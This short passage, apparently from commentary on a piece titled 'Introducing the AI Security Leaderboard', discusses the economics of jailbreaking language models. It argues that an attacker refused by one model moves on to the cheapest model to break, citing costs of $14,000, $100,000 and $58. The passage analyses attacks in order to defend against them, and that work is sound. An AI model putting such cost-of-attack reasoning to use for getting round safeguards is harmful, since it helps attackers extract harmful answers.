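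*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If two models can give the same harmful answer, raising the cost of breaking one from $14,000 to $100,000 makes no difference to an attacker who can break the other for $58.
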